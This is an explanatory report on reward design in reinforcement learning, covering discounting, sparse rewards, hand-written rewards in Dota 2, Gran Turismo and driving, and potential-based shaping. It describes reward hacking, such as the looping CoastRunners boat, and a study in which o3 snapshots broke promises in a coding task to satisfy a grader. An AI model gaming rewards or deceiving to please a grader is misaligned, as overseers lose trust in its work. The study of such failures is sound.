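# Reward design in reinforcement learning: hand-written rewards, intrinsic rewards and verifiable rewards

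## What is a reward function, and what does its designer have to decide?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go or control the cooling of data centres, and more recently to train language models. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a number, and changes so that actions that led to higher numbers become more likely. It learns only from these numbers, without being shown the right action. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and reward design means writing that rule so that the intended behaviour earns the most reward.

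### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, ten squares from its charging dock. At each step it is in some *state*, here the square it stands on, and it takes an *action*, which is to roll one square forward, roll one back, or wait. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, possibly with some chance involved (forward with probability 0.8, say). After every action, the reward function returns a number, the *reward*. For now, the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. Reaching the dock ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task.

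Training does not push up single rewards. It pushes up the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), fixes how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight to the dock gets its reward of 1 on the tenth step, which adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. A robot that takes a slower route and arrives on the twentieth step gets about 0.14. Discounting therefore favours speed, even though this reward function has no term for time. When outcomes depend on chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

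The designer's choice of discount factor, γ, can change which policy is best. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between a loop with an immediate reward of 1 and a loop with a reward of 2 one step later. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5. Knox also calculates that, for a self-driving car that acts ten times a second, a reward shrinks to a tenth of its value in about 2.2 seconds with γ = 0.9 and in about 23 seconds with γ = 0.99. With either value, a collision one minute away hardly affects the return.

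### Intention, task metric and reward function

A reward function is different from the goal it is meant to achieve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) distinguishes the designer's intention, the task metric and the reward function, using the example of a robot arm and a cube. The designer wants the arm to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The task metric is the share of test episodes in which the arm does this, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The reward function used to train the arm is the sum of one term for reaching the cube, one for lifting it and one for holding it. An arm that always drops the cube immediately after lifting it receives the reaching and lifting rewards in every episode but scores zero on the metric.

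Training directly on the metric sometimes works, but the metric often gives an untrained agent too little to learn from. The designer then has to trade off how easy a reward is to optimise against how well it matches the intention. The same paper traces the formal version of this idea to Singh and colleagues in 2009. Let A(R) be the policy produced by training on reward function R, and let F be the metric. The designer's problem is to find the R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)). R need not equal F, since the reward function is a tool for producing a policy and the designer should judge the policy.

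The metric can also fail to capture what the designer intended. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, includes rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View* used such rewards to grade policies, including two scripted by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Each earned at least 75% of the reward supplied with its task. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine also reached 75%, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, but rocking in place is clearly neither walking nor crawling.

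A designer writes a reward function with certain training situations in mind and checks that it leads to the right behaviour there, but the agent may later meet a new kind of terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that a reward function is only an observation about what the designer wants, and that we should interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for.

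### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor reward is *sparse* because it arrives rarely, and only on success. A *dense* reward arrives at most steps, for instance one that depends on the distance to the dock. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the fraction of all possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and calls a reward sparse when that fraction is above zero but far below one. The corridor has ten squares outside the dock and three actions on each, so one of its thirty transitions gives a reward, and its reward density is 1/30.

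An untrained robot that picks its actions at random, with ten steps before the episode times out, reaches the dock only if it rolls forward ten times in a row. The probability of that is one in 3¹⁰, or one in 59,049, so the return is 0 in almost every episode. A learning algorithm makes the actions from better episodes more likely and the actions from worse episodes less likely. If every episode has the same return, the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal doesn't help, since an agent that never arrives gets −1 at every step.

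If the agent sometimes succeeds by chance, a sparse reward may slow learning without preventing it. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The researchers trained it once with a dense reward that depended on the direction and size of each move, and once with a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target. With the sparse reward, the agent learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well.

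So it matters how likely the agent is to hit the target by accident, and density is a poor guide to that. Doubling the corridor's length and the time limit only halves the density, from 1/30 to 1/60, but it cuts the chance of a random success from one in 59,049 to about one in 3.5 billion. The two can even move in opposite directions. When Molinghen and Lenaerts closed off some unrewarded moves on a small map, the density rose, but an agent exploring at random found the exit less often.

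Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analyze mathematically how learning depends on accidental hits. They distinguish rewards that few actions can earn from rewards that come only at the end of a long sequence. In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward by finishing close to a target. The learning signal depends on the probability of hitting the target under the current policy, which falls steeply with distance. By their formula, an agent that starts six target-widths away takes several thousand times as long to learn as one that starts four widths away, where the width includes the agent's own random variation. The number of steps before the reward made little difference, adding only a later phase in which the agent straightened its path.

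That second finding is probably due in large part to the model, in which every action adds to the final position in the same way. Molinghen and Lenaerts studied a harder task, a grid where agents must block laser beams for one another before anyone can leave. They added a reward for crossing each beam, designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and delayed it by zero to four steps. The total available reward stayed the same, but the agents learned better with shorter delays. Delaying reward seems to hinder learning much more when success depends on a few particular actions than when all actions contribute alike.

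### A bonus that keeps the robot from its dock

The obvious remedy for a sparse reward is to reward intermediate behavior as well. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot adds a small bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright and hits nothing. Reaching the dock on the tenth step still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is still 0.9.

A robot that drives to the dock collects ten discounted bonuses, worth 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.51 times the bonus, plus 0.39 for reaching the dock. A robot that stays in the corridor forever collects the bonus at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the bonus.

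| Bonus per step | Return for going to the dock | Return for loitering forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 + 0.39 = 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 + 0.39 = 1.69 | 2.0 |

The best policy goes to the dock when the bonus is 0.1 but never finishes the task when the bonus is 0.2, even though the code has no bugs.

When the robot docks, it gains 1 and gives up all later bonuses, which at that moment are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times the bonus. Loitering therefore earns more than docking whenever the bonus exceeds 1/9, about 0.11, however long the corridor is. This threshold depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.01, so a bonus of 0.1, which was harmless at γ = 0.9, now makes loitering worth 10 and docking only about 1.87. A designer who raised γ to make the robot more far-sighted could therefore cause it to loiter without changing the reward function.

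For tasks like this one, Knox instead recommends a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, with no discounting. The return is then minus the number of steps taken, so waiting lowers it.

The loitering robot is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that fails the task the designer intended. Formal definitions set different thresholds for failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the written reward with a true one and treats the pair as safe only if raising the expected return on the written reward can never lower it on the true one. This condition is so strict that, if the agent may adopt any policy, including random ones, no pair of reward functions meets it unless one of the two is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when optimising the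 written reward leaves the designer worse off than some ordinary starting policy would have. In its example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramp to a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp stand still, and the result is worse than typical human driving.

A *shaping reward* is a bonus that the designer adds, using some knowledge of the task, to speed up learning. Shaping rewards built from differences in a "potential" assigned to each state provably leave the best policies unchanged, but there is no such guarantee for a flat bonus per step. An *intrinsic reward* is based on the agent's own experience, such as novelty or surprise, rather than on success at the task. The simplest version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller reward for each repeat.

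### The designer's three decisions

Somebody has to decide what counts as success, and this is less obvious than it sounds even in a board game. The reward for the Go program AlphaGo was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before that, but Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, notes that human rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won. The programmers had to choose a rule set that a computer could score. Success also comes in degrees, and the sizes of the numbers settle questions of risk that the designer may never have asked. Knox imagines a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is sensible. Yet a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked. Anyone who would rather leave that car in the garage has to put the crash below −90. (All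 this takes for granted that a sum of single numbers can express the goal in the first place, an assumption that textbooks name the reward hypothesis.)

The designer must also decide what intermediate rewards to give for progress toward the goal. With too few, the agent may never receive any reward. If they are the wrong kind or size, the agent can earn more by pursuing them than by completing the task.

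The designer also has to decide who or what computes the reward. Most often, Mathewson writes, a person programs a function that maps the agent's observations and actions to rewards. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the function gives a reward for as long as the pole stays up. Rewards can also come from people's judgements, from a model that has learned to imitate those judgements, or from a program that checks a language model's answers, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each source can reward only what it can detect. *A Bird's-Eye View* includes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reward supplied with the task. At one point, though, it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a force that could cause severe pain but that a person judging the video would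 have trouble seeing.

The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy. Once training is over, the robot can drive to its dock with the reward function switched off. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever inside the agent recognises rubbish and heads for it, and that the agent need not come to value reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high reward without any internal idea of reward, but they show that some models do act on such an idea. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 language model, without its safety training, and fine-tuned copies on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the automated grader rewards. They then gave the models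 a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

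## How do experts write rewards by hand, and how often do they get them wrong?

### Rewards for Go, Dota 2, Gran Turismo and a walking robot

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo, which learned from the win-or-lose reward mentioned above. A reward this sparse can work in Go because when a program plays against copies of itself, one side always wins and gets a 1, however badly both play. AlphaGo also began by imitating the games of human experts, so it didn't start from random moves.

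The video game Dota 2 is harder. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base, and a game takes about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions in April 2019. Its reward function is a weighted sum of events that people who play the game generally regard as good or bad. These are some of the weights:

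| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero in that lane |

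Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers subtracted 0.6 to keep the total reward from being too high. Heroes grow stronger as a game goes on and collect rewards faster, so the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks is worth more than a win at the start of the game, but only about 1.3 after half an hour, when a win is still worth 5. The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that neither team could gain from a game in which both sides got rich.

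The team wrote this function at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of Dota and changed it little afterwards. To see how much the extra rewards mattered, Berner and colleagues trained another agent on wins and losses alone. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The agent trained on wins and losses reached 155. It needed far more games than an agent with the full reward function and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate fights late in the game. The experiment was small, and the team also lengthened the agent's planning horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the reward function was not the only difference. Still, the hand-written rewards seem to have sped up learning more than they made it possible.

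The reward for Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races cars in a PlayStation game, needed more revision. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, started with a reward for each metre of progress along the track and penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall or letting the tyres slip. With this reward, the agent lapped faster than any human but didn't learn to race other cars. It could earn plenty of progress reward by following a fast opponent at a safe distance, while overtaking risked a crash. The designers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. Without the penalty, the agent could have collected extra reward by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it.

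Sportsmanship was harder to write into the reward, because human stewards rely on context to decide who is to blame for a collision. Wurman and colleagues tried several penalties that depended on fault, but test drivers and stewards found the agents much too aggressive. They eventually penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so they added another term for unsporting collisions. The final program beat four of the world's best players in a team event. By then, the designers had tuned the weights separately for each track, and a committee had picked the policies to race from thousands of saved candidates.

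Walking robots usually have even longer lists. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 17 reward terms for a humanoid. Two of them describe the task of walking forward in a straight line at a target speed. Most of the others describe good walking, such as stride length, symmetry between the legs, arm posture, foot slip and soft landings. The weights on these terms matter because a robot also earns reward for standing still. If each score peaks at 1, it gets up to 1.8 per step for being upright, 1 for keeping its body at the right height and 0.05 for not having fallen. Reaching the target speed adds at most 1 at first, and at most 3 after its weight is raised later. Such lists may be longer than necessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and reports robust walking on real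 robots with fewer than ten.

### One small grid and 5,196 reward functions

Most designers choose their weights by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and edit the function. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. A designer who always tests with the same algorithm and settings may end up with a function that works only with that algorithm and those settings, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a training set-up if training with some other function r₂ gives a worse result on the task metric in that set-up, but a better result on average across a wider range of set-ups.

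To measure this, they needed a task small enough to train on thousands of times, so they used a version of Hungry Thirsty, a grid world that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009 in their work on where rewards come from. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some paths. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

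The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The task metric, written as [a, b, c, d], is the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1]. For example, a designer can try to speed up learning by raising b, which rewards the agent for having drunk.

Booth and colleagues let each number in the reward function take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed functions that obviously rewarded drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of every action in every state. They ranked the functions by total steps without hunger over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. If reward functions that work well in one setting also work well in others, the two rankings should be similar.

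The rankings hardly agreed, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Change | Number of reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
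| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairings) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has about a 53.5% chance of also beating it at 0.8, hardly better than a coin toss. For the comparison of algorithms, which took much longer to run, Booth and colleagues used 107 hand-written reward functions. The highest correlation, 0.25, was between PPO and A2C, which both adjust the policy directly.

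Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since ten agents per function give only a rough average. Agents trained with the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] first averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm and practically none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap shrank, as expected for a pair picked for its extreme difference, but it was still large. In 1,000 further runs with another function, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. So the measured correlations may be too low, but the same reward function can clearly succeed in one set-up and fail in another.

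If a researcher tunes a reward function while working with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another, the second may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. The plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C, so in this grid at least, changing the metric by hand didn't always improve results.

### Thirty experts try the task

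Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to design rewards. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could, thinking aloud as they worked. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. Although all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

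To check each submitted function without relying on a learning algorithm, the researchers computed the best policy under the participant's four numbers and discount factor. A function passed if this policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they lay as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) did not encode the task for every layout, so even perfect training would have produced the wrong behaviour in that layout.

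The test was demanding because participants had to find a reward function that worked for every placement of food and water, but the program drew a new placement at random for each agent, so some people may never have seen the hardest one. Designers outside the laboratory also have to write rewards for situations they may not have seen, which is the premise of inverse reward design.

The study's figure for overfitting, 68%, is weaker evidence. It covers only the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in the easy layout. The researchers retrained agents on all of these participants' reward functions, using three standard algorithms instead of the participants' own. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded function produced at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the final one over 5,000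 episodes. Fifteen of the 22 met this criterion. The margin is only four steps per 200-step episode, and a participant with several discarded functions had many chances to cross it. But some cases were extreme. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept an agent trained with the same algorithm fed for about 0.2.

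The recordings suggest why so many functions were invalid. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each seemed and assigned rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which means an agent can sometimes collect the most reward by staying in a state that is only acceptable.

### Why the agent drinks forever

Participant P25 gave 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1.0 to being both, which they considered the worst. P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends, even though the ranking of states looks reasonable.

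Suppose the agent is at the water and the food is 16 steps away, the longest distance in the larger of the study's two grids. The chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. If the agent becomes thirsty on the way, it cannot eat and has to walk back to the water, with a reward of −1 per step.

Even a successful trip to the food yields less reward than staying at the water, if drinking keeps thirst away. The agent receives 0.3 on each of the 16 steps to the food, or 4.8. It then eats for nine steps on average before it becomes thirsty, which adds 9, and the step on which it becomes thirsty adds −0.35. The walk back, hungry and thirsty, adds −16. The total is −2.55 over 42 steps, whereas 42 steps at the water would yield 42 × 0.3 = 12.6.

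P25 probably worked on the smaller grid, where the longest distance is nine steps and the shortest is three. The same sums, without discounting, give:

| Steps from water to food | Chance of arriving before thirst | Return from a completed trip | Return from drinking for as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 6.55 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.35 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 0.19 | −2.55 | 12.6 |

At three steps, a completed trip is worth more than drinking, although trips interrupted by thirst cancel most of that advantage. At nine steps, drinking is worth much more. Under the plain task metric, drinking never earns anything, so the agent has good reason to go for the food.

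The 0.3 causes the problem because it works like the loitering bonus in the corridor. Another participant, P23, noticed this danger and remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. P23's own reward function still gave that state 0.5, and it failed when food and water were far apart.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to professional work. The 30 experts were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven undergraduates from four American universities. To qualify, they only needed to have passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. They had one hour and no colleagues to consult. All the evidence comes from a single toy task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a later study of a tool for choosing between reward functions, recruited 11 practitioners but used a version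 of the same grid. On the other hand, the task should be about as easy as reward design gets, because it involved only four numbers and a known metric.

### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

Published reward functions give some idea of what more experienced designers do. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. (Three of the researchers, Knox among them, also worked on the Hungry Thirsty study, so the two are not fully independent.) They proposed eight checks:

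| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | A higher return for driving than for staying parked, at a crash rate people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages, such as the boat in the game CoastRunners that circles for points |
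| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted more than once |
| Trial and error | A reward function tuned by watching trained agents |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward function, discount factor, length of a time step or conditions for ending an episode |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning sign. For example, OpenAI Five's penalty for killing enemies corrects for a redundant attribute, because the agent is already rewarded for the gold and experience it gains from a kill.

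Checking a reward function's preference order takes only arithmetic. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car moves entirely into the opposite lane, 2 if it moves entirely onto the pavement, and 0.00002 if a collision does the maximum damage. Knox and colleagues imagine a one-kilometre trip on which the car reaches 60 km/h, drifts out of its lane and crashes halfway. The car earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the crash, for a return of about 501. A car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. The researchers could run this check on nine reward functions, and seven gave a higher return for the crash than for staying parked.

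These estimates depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and they leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. For CARLA, at least, discounting would make the problem worse, because the crash penalty comes after the progress reward and would be discounted more.

The two functions that put staying parked above crashing then face the check on risk tolerance. It asks how often trips must succeed before driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. If p is the probability of success, the break-even point is where

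p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked).

One of the two functions is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. At five steps a second, a successful four-second crossing has a return of 0.8, a crash halfway across has a return of −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit has a return of −1. The equation gives p ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, driving has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the car covers at least 110 metres per collision.

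The other function, the most cautious of the nine, breaks even at about one kilometre per collision. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 4,666 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but leaving it out changes little.

The researchers' other checks found similar problems. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping rewards, which encourage a style of driving. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. The researchers studied eight of these 13 papers closely, and none separated its shaping rewards from the reward for the task itself or offered any guarantee that the shaping was safe. Only one of the ten papers they studied closely fully specified the problem in print. All eight teams that described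 how they arrived at their reward function had used trial and error.

The designers can reasonably argue that a small penalty for crashing helps a car learn early in training. If the penalty is large, the car may learn to stay still and stop improving. Knox and colleagues accept that early training may need a smaller penalty, but they would keep it out of the definition of the task. The designer would first set a penalty that reflects how bad a crash really is, then start training with a smaller one and raise it to the true value as the car improves. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to tune for the learning algorithm. Researchers could then compare algorithms using the first, even if each algorithm trained on a different reward.

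## When does an extra reward for progress change what the agent learns to do?

Designers often add shaping rewards because an agent with only the task reward would have to explore too much. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that even the best general-purpose exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, since the reward could be anywhere. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is can save the agent much of this search by rewarding progress towards it. But the agent may then collect the extra reward without ever reaching the goal, as with the loitering robot.

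### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

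*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows how an extra reward for progress can draw an agent away from its goal. In its example, a short row of squares leads to a goal worth 100. Each step costs 1, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, so one step forward and one step back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth between two squares for long enough earns more than it could by going to the goal.

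In the racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by completing it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent with these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players' scores.

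The two failures need different repairs. On the bicycle, an extra reward distracted the agent from a goal that the designers had set. In the boat race, the agent was rewarded only for points, not for finishing. The designers would have had to add a reward for finishing before checking whether the points distracted the agent from it.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can never distract an agent in this way. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward:

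F = γφ(s') − φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses in training. Their theorem is that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment and whatever potentials the designer picks. (Mahajan's lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

The proof follows from adding up the shaping rewards. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. With discounting, the shaping rewards contribute these amounts to the return:

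- first step: γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)
- third step: γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂)

The γφ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, the γ²φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

If the task continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and the discounted shaping rewards add up to −φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since the agent cannot choose its starting state, shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the gaps between them therefore stay the same. As Klassen notes, this means that a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping reward is also nearly optimal without it.

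Take three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 1 and 2, and an agent that goes round the loop from A to B to C and back to A. With γ = 0.9, one lap gives:

| Move | Shaping reward | After discounting | Naive bonus | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.62 | 0 | 0 |
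| Whole lap | | 0 | | 1.9 |

The naive bonus gives the agent 1 for each step forward and no penalty for going back, like the first reward for the bicycle. The agent gets 1.9 on the first lap and about 7.0 in total if it circles forever. A task reward worth less than that won't get the agent to leave the loop. The potential-based reward also rewards the first two moves, but a penalty on the third cancels the whole gain.

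Without the γ in the formula, the agent would still gain from completing a lap. The plain difference φ(s') − φ(s) would give rewards of 1, 1 and −2. The penalty for going back comes last, so discounting shrinks it most, and the lap would earn 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28. Gran Turismo Sophy was likewise penalized for lost progress, in its case for losing ground to other cars.

The corridor robot from the start of the report shows how large a harmless shaping reward can be. With γ = 0.9, a flat bonus of 0.2 per step was enough to keep it from its dock. Now let the potential of each square be minus its distance from the dock. A robot that waits on its starting square, ten squares away, receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, five times as much as the harmful bonus. Yet a step forward from there earns 1.9, and over the long run the sums come out right:

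| Behaviour | Shaping rewards | Task reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits forever | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drives to the dock | 10 | 0.39 | 10.39 |

Docking is better by 0.39, exactly as it was without shaping.

### Is any other extra reward safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the form γφ(s') − φ(s) changes the set of best policies for at least one combination of environment and task reward. So if a designer knows neither the task reward nor how actions lead from one state to another, only added rewards of this form are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Another bonus may do no harm in a particular environment, like the flat bonus of 0.1 in the corridor, but the designer has to know the environment and the task reward to check this.

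The 1999 proof covers environments in which the agent might jump from any state to any other. Designers usually know more than that. They may know that a robot can move only to neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are or how often its wheels slip. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved that potential-based rewards remain the only safe additions under this kind of partial knowledge. Their proof requires that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action leading to each. They also make precise the comparison with physics suggested by the word "potential", where the energy a hiker needs to overcome gravity depends on the heights at the start and end of a walk, not the route.

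Many more changes to the reward are safe when the designer knows the environment completely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of them. For instance, rewards for impossible moves can take any value. But the general condition depends on which actions are optimal in each state, and a designer who already knew that would have little need to train an agent.

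Gupta and colleagues report that designers rarely use potential-based shaping despite the theorem, and they cite OpenAI Five as an example of a heavily hand-crafted reward. This is probably partly because designers often want the extra terms to change the best policy. For example, a potential-based term could not make a walking robot prefer a symmetrical gait in the long run, because the term's contribution to the return would cancel out. The theorem helps only when the task reward already describes everything the designer wants.

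### Shaping as a first guess

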